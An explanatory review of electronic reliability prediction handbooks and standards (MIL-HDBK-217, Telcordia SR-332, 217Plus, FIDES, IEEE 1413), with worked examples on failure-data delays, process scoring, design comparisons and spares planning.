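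The line between the two categories is also hard to draw. A repair log would record the worn wire in the Westinghouse amplifiers as a hardware failure, which would raise the calculated rate, but the cause was a fault common to the batch. Software is grouped with design and manufacturing faults, yet it has a measurable failure rate once someone states the operational profile. For the higher levels, measuring that rate is difficult in practice, because showing a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour at 95% confidence would take 300 million hours without a failure.

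Critics also question whether the prescribed practices work. The standard gives no evidence that software written to level 3 fails a tenth as often as software written to level 2. In an exchange on a system-safety mailing list, Derek Jones argued that nobody would have such evidence until companies published their processes together with the reliability they achieved. Ladkin (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, replied that the evidence exists but is mostly private. One company's industrial sensors had run for well over a decade without a known software error, and civil aircraft carry a great deal of very reliable software developed under aviation standards.

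Ladkin's examples show that careful developers can produce very reliable software, but not how much of that reliability comes from the prescribed practices. Companies that follow a strict standard may also have better engineers, simpler products and more money for testing. Separating these effects would require operating hours and failure counts for many products developed to different levels, including the ones that failed.

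## New components arriving before failure data

Failure records describe parts that people have already used for years. This is a minor problem for resistor types that stay in production for decades, but a serious one for chips, because a manufacturer may stop selling a chip before anyone has enough records to estimate its failure rate.

### How long the records take

Suppose a chipmaker wants to show with 95% confidence that a chip's failure rate is no higher than 10 FIT (10 failures per billion device-hours). If no chips fail in T device-hours of testing, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/T, so the test takes 300 million device-hours, equivalent to running 10,000 chips non-stop for 3.4 years. The chip has at least an 80% chance of passing this test only if its true rate is about 0.7 FIT or lower.

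Estimating the rate takes longer than setting a limit on it. At 10 FIT, the same 10,000 chips would take more than 11 years to produce ten failures.

The U.S. Army Missile R&D Command's *Storage Reliability Analysis Summary Report* (1978) includes records of 5,834 hybrid circuits, which combine chips and other components in one package. They spent a combined 38 million hours in storage, an average of nine months each, without a failure. The Army lists their failure rate as below 26.3 FIT, which is one failure divided by 38 million hours. The upper limit at 95% confidence is 79 FIT. Lowering that limit to 10 FIT would have required storing the same circuits for nearly six years without a failure.

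Publication adds more delay. Revisions B to F of MIL-HDBK-217 came out about five years apart on average, so a new failure rate would typically have waited two or three years for the next edition. With the 3.4 years of running time, the total is about six years. Peter and colleagues put the life cycle of computers and mobile phones, from design to discontinuation, at two to five years, and developers often replace AI models sooner than that.

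Mass production can shorten the first delay. A million phones that are always on accumulate 300 million hours in less than two weeks. But those hours can't be used to measure ageing, because each phone has run for less than two weeks, and the phone's maker may not publish its records. A chip's failure rate in phones may also be a poor predictor of its failure rate in an aircraft.

### From 0.4 failures per million hours to 13 seconds

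Revision A avoided the need for failure data on each new chip by assigning all integrated circuits the same rate, 0.4 failures per million hours. A designer could therefore cut the predicted rate from 4 to 0.4 by replacing ten simple chips with one that did all their work, however complicated the new chip was.

Revision B made the predicted failure rate depend on complexity, measured by the number of logic gates or bits of memory. Complexity then grew much faster than data could be collected for the handbook. Peter and colleagues estimate that the number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of nearly 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, between 1965 and 1995.

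The best-known result is an MTBF of 13 seconds. According to Peter and colleagues, it came from extending revision B's model for 4K memory chips, which hold about 4,000 bits, to 64K chips. Electronics Cooling gives the same figure, but neither source includes the calculation.

The revision B formulas that the U.S. Army Missile R&D Command printed in January 1978 do not reproduce it. For this type of memory, with B bits, the two complexity factors are

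C₁ = 0.00199 × B^0.603 and C₂ = 0.00056 × B^0.644

A 64K chip has 65,536 bits, so the factors are 1.6 and 0.7. With every other multiplier set to 1, the chip has 2.3 failures per million hours, or an MTBF of about 430,000 hours. The multipliers would have to raise the failure rate by a factor of more than 100 million to bring the MTBF down to 13 seconds.

The formula for large logic chips can produce such a figure, because its factors grow exponentially with the number of gates, N:

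C₁ = 0.0187 × exp(0.00471N) and C₂ = 0.013 × exp(0.00423N)

The table again sets the other multipliers to 1.

| Gates | Failures per million hours | MTBF |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 2,300 years |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 38 years |
| 2,000 | 292 | 143 days |
| 5,000 | 336 million | 11 seconds |

The 13 seconds may therefore come from an earlier version of the memory model that also used an exponential. An exponential can fit data from a narrow range of small chips about as well as a gentler curve, and the two differ noticeably only when applied to a much larger chip.

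Choosing another handbook did not reliably solve the problem. Electronics Cooling reports predictions from several handbooks for a board with seventy 64K memory chips in a sheltered indoor site at 40 °C. They ranged from 700 FIT, equivalent to an MTBF of 163 years, to 4,240,460 FIT, equivalent to an MTBF of ten days.

### Using the nearest old part

In a 1993 comparison that Peter and colleagues reprint, Cushing and colleagues estimated that MIL-HDBK-217 took five to eight years to cover new devices. Some entries, such as those for connectors, went more than 20 years without an update.

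Updates could be large when they came. Pandian and colleagues report that revision F cut the complexity factors for memory chips twentyfold. According to the foreword to *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment*, the Department of Defense revised these factors to reflect newer, more reliable devices. The factor for the chip's package did not change, so the total predicted failure rate fell by less than a factor of twenty. If the silicon contributed 0.40 failures per million hours under revision E and the package 0.10, the total would fall from 0.50 to 0.12.

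When the handbook doesn't cover a part, an engineer has to use the closest match. Peter and colleagues give the examples of lithium-ion batteries, supercapacitors and insulated-gate bipolar transistors, which switch large currents. They point out that using the closest match can make a new part look as unreliable as its predecessors. If revision F was right, the predicted failure rate in the memory example was four times too high before the update. A designer who believed the earlier prediction might have added a backup unit or extra cooling that the equipment didn't need.

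The Department did something similar in the handbook in 1991, when it applied its model for older sealed packages with two rows of pins to surface-mount packages, even though surface-mount solder joints can fail in different ways. It added a separate model for those joints in 1995. A close match can therefore also make a prediction too optimistic if the new part has a failure mechanism that the old one lacked.

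### Whether mechanisms outlast devices

Cushing and colleagues argue that physics of failure avoids the wait for failure data because its models describe failure mechanisms rather than devices. A new chip still has metal conductors that current can erode and insulators that voltage can break down. Electronics Cooling adds that engineers have long designed buildings and bridges this way, since they usually build only one and can't test it to failure first. But a bridge designer can add a large safety margin and never needs to forecast a failure rate.

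Experts consulted by the aerospace industry broadly agreed that physics-based methods cover new parts better. In a 2011 comparison of eight prediction methods, they scored each on how well it covered old, current and near-future technologies. Bechtold and colleagues report that MIL-HDBK-217F scored 4 and the draft of revision G, which has newer data, scored only 5. The two physics-based programs each scored 8.

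Chips with features smaller than 130 nanometres (billionths of a metre) are a harder test. If each generation makes the conductors 30% narrower and 30% thinner, which halves their cross-section, but the current falls by only 30%, the current density rises by 43%. Under Black's equation with n equal to 2, the median life then halves. Going from 130 to 45 nanometres takes three such steps, so a median life of 40 years would fall to less than five if designers changed nothing else.

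Electromigration also occurred in older chips, but in these it had become fast enough to matter within the life of the equipment. An engineer could work this out from the dimensions alone using a physical model, but not from a handbook rate for older chips. This is the strongest evidence for Cushing and colleagues' argument.

But manufacturers did change other things, including the metals and insulators, and each change calls for new constants. Bechtold and colleagues write that the dominant failure mechanisms change along with the technology, so someone has to keep updating and validating the models. Pandian and colleagues, who favour physics of failure, also expect chips below 100 nanometres to have more distinct failure mechanisms than earlier ones. An engineer can reuse the equations for known mechanisms, but not necessarily their constants or the list of mechanisms that matter. Accelerated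 tests can supply new constants within months, still much faster than waiting for field records.

#### Chips that wear out in service

Early wear-out matters most to owners who keep equipment for a long time. Bechtold and colleagues note that aerospace equipment stays in service for 20 to 30 years, and that makers of commercial chips have little incentive to design for that. In *A Survey of Electronics Obsolescence and Reliability*, a report for the Australian defence department, O'Dowd finds few design margins beyond the commercial warranty period. When a chip goes out of production, the owner may also have to replace it with a newer one that has no field record either.

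The concern that chips are wearing out early rests on limited evidence. The chart of falling service lives in Bechtold and colleagues' report is an extrapolation from a 2005 industry roadmap. According to a PRWeb press release, the car and server industries have also observed ageing, but the release includes no failure counts.

The industry has nevertheless acted on the risk. SAE International's *Process for Assessment and Mitigation of Early Wearout of Life-Limited Microcircuits* (2019) sets out how to assess the lifetime of such chips and what to do if it is too short. One reason for the standard was SAE International's stated concern that companies that deal with the problem would otherwise be at a competitive disadvantage. Without a standard, a supplier that includes wear-out in its prediction could lose a contract to one that ignores it.

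A failure rate is still needed for causes that these assessments leave out. *Lifetime predictions of Deep Sub-Micron commercial EEE parts for space applications* (Molière, 2016) describes the method Airbus Group uses for commercial digital chips below 130 nanometres. The method covers wear-out but excludes radiation and electrical overstress. Because physical models of wear-out leave out other causes of failure, AVSI combined them with models of random failure rates.

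### Prediction by similarity

Engineers can also start from the field record of a similar earlier product and adjust it for known differences. Suppose an earlier controller had 40 failures in 8 million hours, and its maker investigated each failure. The new controller has twice as many capacitors, half as many connectors and a new processor.

| Cause | Failures of earlier product | Rate per million hours | Change in new product | Predicted rate per million hours |
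|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitors | 12 | 1.50 | Twice as many | 3.00 |
| Connectors | 8 | 1.00 | Half as many | 0.50 |
| A design fault | 6 | 0.75 | Corrected | 0 |
| Everything else | 14 | 1.75 | None | 1.75 |
| Total | 40 | 5.00 | | 5.25 |

This record includes failures caused by design, assembly and handling, which a parts list does not. Setting the design fault to zero is optimistic, because the new design may contain its own mistakes. Keeping the old 0.75 as an allowance for them would raise the total to 6.00. The counts are also small, and with 40 failures the 95% confidence interval for the earlier product's true rate is about 3.6 to 6.8.

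The record contains nothing about the new processor, so its failure rate has to come from a test or a physical model. If it passed the standard test of 231 chips, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 51 FIT, or about 0.05 failures per million hours. Even if the true rate were ten times that limit, the processor would add only a tenth to the controller's total failure rate. Early wear-out would be far more serious. If the processor had a median life of six years, it would have failed in half of the controllers by then, while all other causes together would have stopped about a quarter.

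Similarity is a fair assumption when the two products share most of their design, come from the same factory and do the same job in the same conditions. For Pandian and colleagues, the ideal data for a prediction are field data from the same type of item in the same operating environment. They add that the engineer needs running times for surviving units as well as failed ones. The oldest units should also have run for about as long as the new product has to last, or the data will not show wear-out.

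Even an identical design may not meet these conditions. Electronics Cooling describes a Westinghouse radar that was used in a fighter, in a bomber and at the top of a ship's mast, with different packaging, reliability and maintenance needs in each. A part can also change while its part number stays the same. *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Airborne Electronic Hardware Issues and Emerging Solutions* (Condra, Horan and colleagues, 2017) lists unknown changes among the problems of using commercial parts in aircraft.

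The assumption is weakest for a part made with a new material or much smaller features, since the engineer can't adjust for a failure mechanism that didn't appear in the earlier product. Bechtold and colleagues suggest matching the effort to the part. Conservative estimates may be enough for older technologies under light loads, which leaves more time for detailed physical models of the newest chips.

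## Later handbooks and the IEEE 1413 standard

The telephone and car industries began adapting MIL-HDBK-217 to their own equipment in the 1980s, and other groups have written successors since. Nearly all of these handbooks still start with a constant base failure rate for each part and adjust it. The successors differ from MIL-HDBK-217 mainly in where the base rates come from and how the adjustments combine. Some also let the engineer add test results or a score for the quality of the manufacturer's work.

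### Telcordia SR-332

SR-332 began as the handbook of Bellcore, the telephone industry's research company. Peter and colleagues give its formula as

λ = λ(base) × π(quality) × π(stress) × π(temperature)

This is close to the parts-stress calculation in MIL-HDBK-217, but the data come from commercial telecommunications equipment. *Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates for Space Electrical, Electromechanical, and Electronic (EEE)* (Kosinski, Schow and colleagues, 2024), a guide for the US space industry, lists Issue 4, from 2016, as the latest edition.

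In SR-332, the environment factor applies to a whole circuit card rather than to each part. An engineer who mixes failure rates from SR-332 and another handbook on one card can therefore easily adjust some parts for the environment twice, or not at all. SR-332 also has a first-year multiplier for early failures, which depends on how long the factory burned the part in. If the multiplier were 3, a part with a steady rate of 10 FIT would average 30 FIT in its first year. SR-332 has no matching adjustment for wear-out.

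Kosinski and colleagues count it as an advantage that SR-332 is less conservative than MIL-HDBK-217, "implying more accurate". A less conservative prediction is more accurate only for products whose failure rates MIL-HDBK-217 overestimates. For most of the SINCGARS radios, a lower predicted failure rate would have been even further from the test results.

### Merging a prediction with data

SR-332 lets engineers combine a prediction with results from burn-in, laboratory tests or the field. The method is Bayesian, so engineers start with the prediction and revise it using these results. They first decide how much weight to give the prediction relative to the data.

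Suppose the handbook gives 2 failures per million hours, and the engineer treats this as equivalent to having seen 2 failures in 1 million hours. The product then runs for 4 million hours and fails 5 times. The merged estimate is

(2 + 5) / (1 + 4) = 1.4 failures per million hours

This rate lies between the predicted rate of 2.0 and the observed rate of 1.25, and is closer to the observed one because the observations represent four times as many hours. The simple addition works if the failure rate is constant and the engineer describes the uncertainty in it with a gamma distribution, the usual choice. Under the same assumptions, the 95% range for the true rate narrows from 0.24–5.6 before the field data to 0.56–2.6 after.

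The next table shows how much depends on the weight of the prediction, which is 2 failures per million hours in every row.

| What the prediction is worth | Merged rate after 5 failures in 4 million hours | Merged rate after no failures in 4 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 failures in 0.1 million hours | 1.27 | 0.05 |
| 2 failures in 1 million hours | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| 20 failures in 10 million hours | 1.79 | 1.43 |

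The choice of weight changes the result by less than half when there are five failures, but by a factor of 29 when there are none. Merging gives an estimate even when nothing has failed, but that estimate mostly reflects how much the engineer trusts the handbook.

### 217Plus

217Plus grew out of work that the US Air Force's Rome laboratory funded in the 1990s. Its first version was a program called PRISM. The Reliability Information Analysis Center, funded by the Department of Defense, released 217Plus in July 2006. Kosinski and colleagues list 2015 Notice 1 as the latest version.

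It adds up separate failure rates for different causes:

λ = λ(operating)π(operating) + λ(storage)π(storage) + λ(cycling)π(cycling) + λ(solder)π(solder) + λ(overstress)

The last term covers damage from excess voltage or current and from static electricity. Each multiplier affects only its own term. Nicholls (2007), in *New Reliability Prediction Methodology Incorporates Field and Test Experience*, an article from the centre that developed 217Plus, argues that this avoids the unrealistic results MIL-HDBK-217 gives when every factor is at its highest or lowest value.

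If each of the five terms contributes 2 FIT, the total is 10 FIT. If a hotter location then raises the operating multiplier tenfold, adding the terms gives 28 FIT, whereas multiplying the whole rate by ten would give 100. If the storage and cycling multipliers also rise tenfold, adding the terms gives 64 FIT, and applying all three increases to the whole rate gives 10,000. The sum is more believable, but it assumes that the causes act separately. Peter and colleagues dispute this assumption because temperature cycling cracks solder joints.

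Nicholls also explains why the quality factor in MIL-HDBK-217 was hard to estimate. Military-grade parts were used mostly in harsh environments and commercial parts in mild ones. If nearly all the parts in fighters are military grade and nearly all those in offices are commercial, analysts can't use failure records to separate the effect of the environment from the effect of the grade.

#### Scores for the developer's processes

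217Plus replaces the quality factor with process grades, which rate how well the developer handles seven causes of failure, including design, manufacturing and the choice of parts. The grades determine a multiplier for the total failure rate of all the parts, which is 1 for typical commercial practice.

Nicholls compares predictions for a circuit card of about 240 parts at 70 °C. The table lists them in failures per million operating hours and leaves out some older handbooks.

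| Method | Ground benign | Ground fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 217Plus, best commercial practice | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| British Telecom, fifth edition | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| 217Plus, typical commercial practice | 4.89 | 6.04 |
| 217Plus, worst commercial practice | 19.65 | 24.27 |
| MIL-HDBK-217F, Notice 2 | 26.76 | 119.21 |
| Bellcore, Issue 4 | 35.43 | 53.14 |
| Bellcore, Issue 5 | 137.85 | 275.70 |

The process grades alone change the 217Plus prediction by a factor of 65, while moving the card from a sheltered site to an equipment rack changes it by only 24%. Two successive issues of Bellcore's handbook differ by a factor of four or five. Nicholls finds the low 217Plus figures encouraging because MIL-HDBK-217 has a reputation for pessimistic predictions, but the comparison includes no field results for the card.

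For field results, Nicholls cites studies of PRISM. Raytheon compared PRISM predictions with failures of three military aircraft units and found differences of no more than 3% for two of them and 18% for the third. This agreement is far better than any result for MIL-HDBK-217, and perhaps too good. The random error in a count of failures is roughly its square root, so measuring a rate to within 3% takes about 1,000 failures. Nicholls gives no failure counts. Northrop Grumman's first PRISM predictions for three circuit cards were too optimistic, but they improved when engineers replaced the default stresses with more realistic ones.

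Nicholls also reports that Raytheon's differences fell below 0.6% after merging. If Raytheon merged in the same field data it then used for the comparison, the agreement is almost no evidence of the prediction's accuracy, because enough field data will bring any starting estimate close to the observed rate.

### FIDES

French defence and aerospace companies, including Airbus, Thales and MBDA, developed FIDES under the supervision of the French Ministry of Defence. In slides posted on ESCIES, the French defence procurement agency explains that companies had been correcting MIL-HDBK-217F with their own factors, but these worked less and less well. The agency also considered 217Plus unsuitable for rugged equipment with complicated patterns of use.

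The first edition came out in 2004. Its basic formula is

λ = λ(physical) × π(part manufacturing) × π(process)

For the physical term, the engineer divides the product's life into phases. In each phase, every relevant stress, such as heat, temperature cycling or vibration, has a base rate and an acceleration factor. Another factor allows for accidental overloads. The engineer adds up the rates within each phase and then averages the phases by their length. Suppose an aircraft unit has a rate of 50 FIT during 2,000 hours of flight a year and 5 FIT during the other 6,760 hours. Then

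λ(physical) = (2,000 × 50 + 6,760 × 5) / 8,760 = 15 FIT

This describes the unit's use in much more detail than a single label such as "ground fixed".

#### How an audit changes the prediction

Gaonkar sets out the formulas for the other two factors in the 2009 edition. For chips and other active parts, the manufacturing factor is

π(part manufacturing) = exp(1.39 × (1 − part grade) − 0.69)

The part grade runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the maker's quality certificates, the part's qualification tests and the buyer's experience with the supplier. The factor is about 2 for the worst grade and 0.5 for the best.

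The process factor comes from an audit of the companies that design, build and maintain the product:

π(process) = exp(2.079 × (1 − process grade))

The factor runs from 1 for a perfect grade to 8 for a grade of zero, since 2.079 is the natural logarithm of 8. PTC's *FIDES Process Grade Scoring* gives the same range. Auditors ask, for example, whether the company has put someone in charge of reliability studies and whether it collects customers' comments on reliability. They rate each answer from level 1 to level 4. According to ReliaSoft's *Pi Process Factors*, level 4 on every question earns a grade of 1, and level 3 on every question earns about two-thirds, which doubles the predicted failure rate.

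The default factors for the aircraft unit, 1.6 for manufacturing and 4 for process, raise the prediction from 15 FIT to nearly 100. For the same parts in the same aircraft, the best scores would give about 8 FIT and the worst about 240.

Gaonkar points out that auditors can also leave questions they consider irrelevant out of the score, and that users can change the weight of each stage of the product's life. If a company earns 60 marks out of 100, its process factor is 2.3. Dropping a 10-mark question on which it scored zero raises its grade to 60 out of 90 and cuts the predicted failure rate by 13%.

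### The Maryland assessment of FIDES

Design and manufacturing mistakes cause many failures, so Gaonkar's 2021 University of Maryland thesis goes too far in arguing that these scores measure the risk of choosing a supplier and have no place in a reliability prediction. The weak point is the size of the factor. Explaining why a bad audit should mean eight times as many failures as a good one would require the data behind the formula, but a co-developer of FIDES told the Maryland researchers in 2019 that the database was confidential.

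On its website, the FIDES group presents the method as an application of physics of failure, supported by test data, field returns and existing models. Gaonkar rejects this description. FIDES uses one activation energy for a whole family of parts, and the engineer enters a chip's package type but not the materials or dimensions inside it. The calculation can show a designer that wider temperature swings raise the failure rate, but it doesn't identify which mechanism will cause a failure or which solder joint will crack first. FIDES is probably best understood as a handbook that takes the mathematical form of its factors from physics.

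#### Comparison with failure data

Gaonkar compares FIDES predictions with published tests of three parts. Each figure is the time by which 63% of the parts fail.

| Part | Test conditions | FIDES prediction (hours) | Test result (hours) | Prediction divided by result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tantalum capacitor | 85 °C, 85% humidity, 7.9 volts | 1.3 million | 760 | 1,700 |
| White light-emitting diode | 110 °C, 85% humidity, no power | 1 million | 721 | 1,400 |
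| Blue light-emitting diode | 120 °C, 70% humidity, 20 milliamps | 16 million | 719 | 22,000 |

Changing the audit scores can't close gaps of this size. But the comparison is a poor test of how well FIDES predicts failures in service, because the tests were accelerated and the capacitor ran at 25% above its rated 6.3 volts. All three parts also showed wear-out, which FIDES excludes. Its users must make sure no part will wear out during the product's life, though Gaonkar notes that FIDES gives them no method for checking this.

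The capacitor result does show a real omission in FIDES, which has no humidity term for these capacitors even though humidity shortens their life. Its prediction would be the same in a dry climate as in a humid one.

There is little field evidence on FIDES. Gaonkar cites a 2005 study by Marin and Pollard of three circuit cards on ships, in which FIDES had mixed results. In a 2009 study, Held and Fritz found FIDES too optimistic for an aircraft control unit, but they didn't use the default process factor. Both studies used the 2004 edition.

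#### The 2022 edition and IEC 63142

The current edition is FIDES 2022, which became available in English in July 2023. The FIDES website team's forum thread, *FIDES 2022 French Guide Release And now English (19/07/2023)* (tourtelier_d, 2023), lists the main changes, including new categories of chip package, a separate treatment of power semiconductors, a new model for film capacitors and updates to the process factor. The group's free software still calculated failure rates only for the 2009 edition, and the team expected to release a replacement in late 2025.

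The Maryland centre repeated its main criticisms for the new edition. In *Assessment of the FIDES Guide 2022 Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Reliability Prediction*, Gaonkar, Patil and colleagues (2023) object to the constant failure rate, the missing materials and dimensions, and the subjective inputs.

FIDES may also become an international standard, IEC 63142. DIN, the German standards body, started work on its version in February 2021 and still listed it as a project in January 2026, under the title *A global methodology for reliability data prediction of electronic components*. Bourret and Fifis (2025) name MIL-HDBK-217F and FIDES as the two main approaches in the space industry. However, Kosinski and colleagues note that US companies have been slower than European ones to accept FIDES.

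### Other successors

| Handbook | Edition | What it changed | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITA 51.1 (US industry) | 2013, reaffirmed 2018 | Quality factors for commercial parts | The formulas of MIL-HDBK-217F, and its factors for military-grade parts |
| SN 29500 (Siemens) | Twelve separate documents | Base rates, with adjustments for voltage and temperature | Constant rates and multiplication |
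| GJB/Z 299 (China) | Revision C | Little, according to US reviewers | Most of the approach of MIL-HDBK-217F |
| IEC TR 63162 (international) | June 2025 | Base rates for one set of standard conditions | Constant rates during a part's useful life |

The VITA group wanted consistency more than precision. Bechtold, who chaired it, explains that a factor didn't need a rigorous derivation as long as the results made sense and companies could standardize on it.

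The status of SN 29500 is less clear. Peter and colleagues list it as cancelled, but Kosinski and colleagues include it in their 2024 review. They also mistakenly treat it as the same document as IEC 61709. IEC 61709 contains formulas for converting a failure rate from one set of conditions to another, but no failure rates.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) withdrew its *Reliability data handbook* (2004) in 2017 and replaced it with IEC 61709. The new tables in IEC's *Electric components* (2025) supply failure rates for the formulas in IEC 61709. The committee that wrote the tables found that different handbooks give fairly similar rates under standard conditions. If so, much of the disagreement over Nicholls's circuit card may come from the adjustments for heat, quality and environment rather than the base rates.

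The IEC tells engineers to use their own data first, then the manufacturer's, and a handbook only if they have neither. Kosinski and colleagues similarly prefer records from orbit, then life tests on the ground. But they warn that manufacturers may publish only the last few years of data, which can hide early failures, and that a manufacturer's figure may be a MIL-HDBK-217 prediction.

### IEEE 1413

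A buyer who sees only an MTBF can't tell which of these methods produced it or what the engineer assumed. IEEE 1413, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, requires engineers to state each prediction's inputs, assumptions, data sources, method and uncertainties, but doesn't prescribe which method to use.

The engineer would report that the example board's predicted 0.322 failures per million hours came from the parts-count tables in MIL-HDBK-217F. The engineer would also list the quality factor of 2.0 and the "ground fixed" environment, and explain that the handbook assumes constant failure rates and gives no confidence levels. If someone then changed the environment to "ground benign" to get a lower figure, a reader could see the change and ask whether the rack had actually been moved to a milder environment.

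The standard's questions are also useful for comparing methods, but people can disagree about the answers. Peter and colleagues adapted a comparison from IEEE 1413.1, the standard's companion guide. Six years later, Gaonkar used similar questions to assess the same 2009 edition of FIDES.

| Does FIDES … | Peter and colleagues (2015) | Gaonkar (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| identify failure mechanisms? | Yes | No |
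| account for materials and geometry? | Yes, where relevant | No |
| account for the quality of parts? | Yes | No |
| allow for new reliability data? | Yes | No |
| give confidence levels? | No | No |

The difference seems to come from how strictly each assessment applied the questions. It doesn't come from opposing groups of researchers, since two of the three people who wrote the first assessment supervised the second. For example, FIDES has a factor for part quality, but Gaonkar doesn't accept that a manufacturer's certificates show how good its parts are.

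The current edition is IEEE 1413-2026. According to CALCE's announcement of 30 June 2026, *Publication of IEEE Std 1413-2026*, the revision is meant to let users judge a prediction's strengths and weaknesses and compare predictions for the same hardware. Diganta Das, who co-wrote the 2015 critique of MIL-HDBK-217, chaired the group that prepared it. Compliance makes a prediction easier to check but doesn't make it accurate, since an engineer can fully document a calculation that uses thirty-year-old failure rates. CALCE expects a new edition of IEEE 1413.1, with guidance on selecting and using predictions, in 2027.

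## Using handbook figures to compare designs and plan spares

Even supporters of MIL-HDBK-217 accept that its predictions are often inaccurate. In 1990 Seymour Morris, a supporter whom *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* later named as the handbook's contact at the Air Force's Rome laboratory, wrote that the handbook was not meant to predict field reliability. He added that in general it "does not do a very good job in an absolute sense". Peter and colleagues reprint this remark as evidence against the handbook.

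The Department of Defense lists other uses for predictions in *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment*. Engineers can compare alternative designs, find the parts that contribute most to failure, and decide whether equipment needs cooling or backup units. They can also judge whether a part is failing too often in service, and estimate probabilities for a safety analysis. According to the Department, none of these uses requires the prediction to match the failure rate in the field. That is true of only some of them, so the poor field results still matter for the others.

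### Early estimates and overstressed parts

An engineer can make a parts-count prediction while the design is still on paper. In *The Merits and Limitations of Reliability Predictions*, Economou, an engineer at the network-equipment maker Brocade, defines the value of a prediction as its benefit minus its cost. Economou judges that a handbook prediction is most valuable during development, when there is nothing to test, and that its value falls once prototypes exist. Economou did not measure this, but the alternatives do need more information. A test requires hardware, and a physical model requires dimensions and loads.

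The handbook can also direct attention to overstressed parts, but only through the parts-stress procedure, which requires a nearly finished circuit, so an engineer can't have both advantages at once. Finding an overstressed part doesn't depend on accurate failure rates either. If a transistor runs at 98% of its rated voltage, comparing the two voltages reveals the problem. PTC's *Scenario Modelling*, a guide for users of prediction software, says the true benefit of prediction is this kind of systematic analysis rather than the absolute values. The list of stresses would provide most of that benefit even without the MTBF.

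### When errors cancel

Suppose the handbook's part failure rates are four times too high, and each product also has failures from design, assembly and other causes that the handbook leaves out. The table compares the failures per million hours of two versions of one product and a rival maker's product.

| Product | Predicted rate | True rate from parts | True rate from other causes | True total |
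|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 10 | 2.5 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Second version, with fewer connectors | 8 | 2.0 | 6 | 8.0 |
| Rival maker's product | 12 | 3.0 | 1 | 4.0 |

The prediction ranks the two versions correctly because the same team builds both and the errors affect them equally. But it predicts a 20% improvement when the actual improvement is 6%, so a designer who pays extra for the second version may be paying too much.

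The rival product has the worst predicted failure rate but the best true one, because its maker makes fewer mistakes. Economou considers handbook predictions well suited to comparing competing products, but only as a first approximation and provided everyone follows the same procedure. Peter and colleagues say engineers can't use them for this at all. The evidence is closer to their view, since two of the SINCGARS radios had the same predicted MTBF, but one ran twelve times as long between failures as the other.

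Errors may not cancel even within one design if they differ between types of part. Kosinski and colleagues, who recommend using handbook results to compare options, calculated failure rates for an imaginary satellite circuit card with 100 parts. MIL-HDBK-217 gave 198 FIT for one coil and 62 FIT for a transformer, while newer sources gave 0.7 FIT for the coil and 21 FIT for the transformer. If the newer figures are right, a designer who used the handbook to decide which of the two to replace would choose the wrong one.

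The predicted failure rate for the whole card was about 20,800 FIT using the handbook and 190 FIT using the newer sources. Four copies of one USB chip accounted for 92% of the handbook total. Kosinski and colleagues extrapolated the handbook's model to the 200,000 logic gates they assumed the chip had, more than three times the model's limit. They called the result, 4,796 FIT per chip, "ridiculous" and replaced it with 26 FIT, based on the manufacturer's life tests. With the original figure, removing every other part from the card would lower the predicted failure rate by only 8%.

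However, the handbook total isn't a full MIL-HDBK-217 prediction. For at least eight other types of chip, the handbook figure is exactly ten times the newer one, which suggests that nobody calculated it from the handbook's models.

### Electronics that nobody can repair

The JUNO neutrino detector in southern China was designed to use about 20,000 large light sensors, with electronics sealed in steel housings under water. Nobody can reach the electronics once the detector is full, so the designers wanted fewer than 0.5% of them to fail in six years. If the failure rate is constant, this limit corresponds to 95 FIT for each sensor's electronics.

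In *Embedded Readout Electronics R&D for the Large PMTs in the JUNO Experiment*, Bellato, Bergnoli and colleagues (2020) estimated the failure rate of a candidate design. They used MIL-HDBK-217F as the baseline and FIDES as a cross-check, with manufacturers' figures for some parts. They took the failure rate of the circuit-board assembly from FIDES because MIL-HDBK-217F lacked models for surface-mount parts. They considered the MIL-HDBK-217F results reasonable for most parts but too pessimistic for modern chips.

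The estimates were 107 FIT for the control unit, 50 for the high-voltage unit, 40 for the power board and 30 for the cables. The total of 227 FIT is more than twice the target and would mean about 240 failures in six years instead of 100.

The estimates helped the team find weak points. They changed parts on the power board several times to lower its estimated failure rate, until a single coil dominated that rate and they could find no better one. On the control unit, capacitors contributed most to the failure rate, but the more reliable type was too large to fit.

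Whether the design would meet the target, however, depends on the absolute failure rate. If the estimates were three times too high, the design already met the target. Bellato and colleagues deliberately made the estimates cautious by treating every part as essential, so a broken temperature sensor counted as much as a broken data link. They wrote before the detector was finished and had no field results to compare with the estimates. Agreement with FIDES would not have confirmed the estimates, because handbooks can agree with each other and still be wrong.

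### How many spares to buy

NSWC Crane gives the number of spares needed as one reason for studying reliability. Suppose a fleet will run for 200,000 hours in total before the next delivery of spares, and the predicted MTBF is 20,000 hours. The expected number of failures, m, is 200,000/20,000, or 10. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of exactly k failures is

exp(−m) × mᵏ / k!

Adding up these probabilities from k = 0 shows that 15 spares are enough with 95% probability. The table shows what happens if the prediction is wrong and nobody repairs failed units in the meantime.

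| True MTBF (hours) | Expected failures | Spares needed for 95% cover | Chance that 15 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 2.5 | 5 | Over 99.9% |
| 20,000 | 10 | 15 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 28 | 16% |
| 4,000 | 50 | 62 | Less than 1 in 100 million |

If the true MTBF were 4,000 hours, a fivefold error, the spares would run out about a third of the way through. Some errors in the Army survey were far larger. PTC counts a prediction within a factor of two of the achieved MTBF as good agreement, but even a twofold error could reduce the cover from 95% to 16%. Planning spares therefore does need a prediction that matches the MTBF achieved in the field.

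An underestimated failure rate is less of a risk for owners who can reorder spares quickly. After 40,000 fleet hours they would have expected two failures and seen about ten, which is enough to show that the prediction is wrong. The risk is greater for owners who have to buy all their spares at once, for example because production is about to end.

A company can also use its own records to correct its predictions. Economou describes a telecommunications product with a predicted failure rate of 5% and a measured rate of 2% over two years, with both rates altered to protect company data. Dividing the prediction for the next product by 2.5 gives a first estimate of its true rate. Economou reports that this technique has been 80% to 100% accurate, but doesn't say for how many products. The method is plausible for products from one company, for the same reason that errors cancel when comparing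 two versions of a design.

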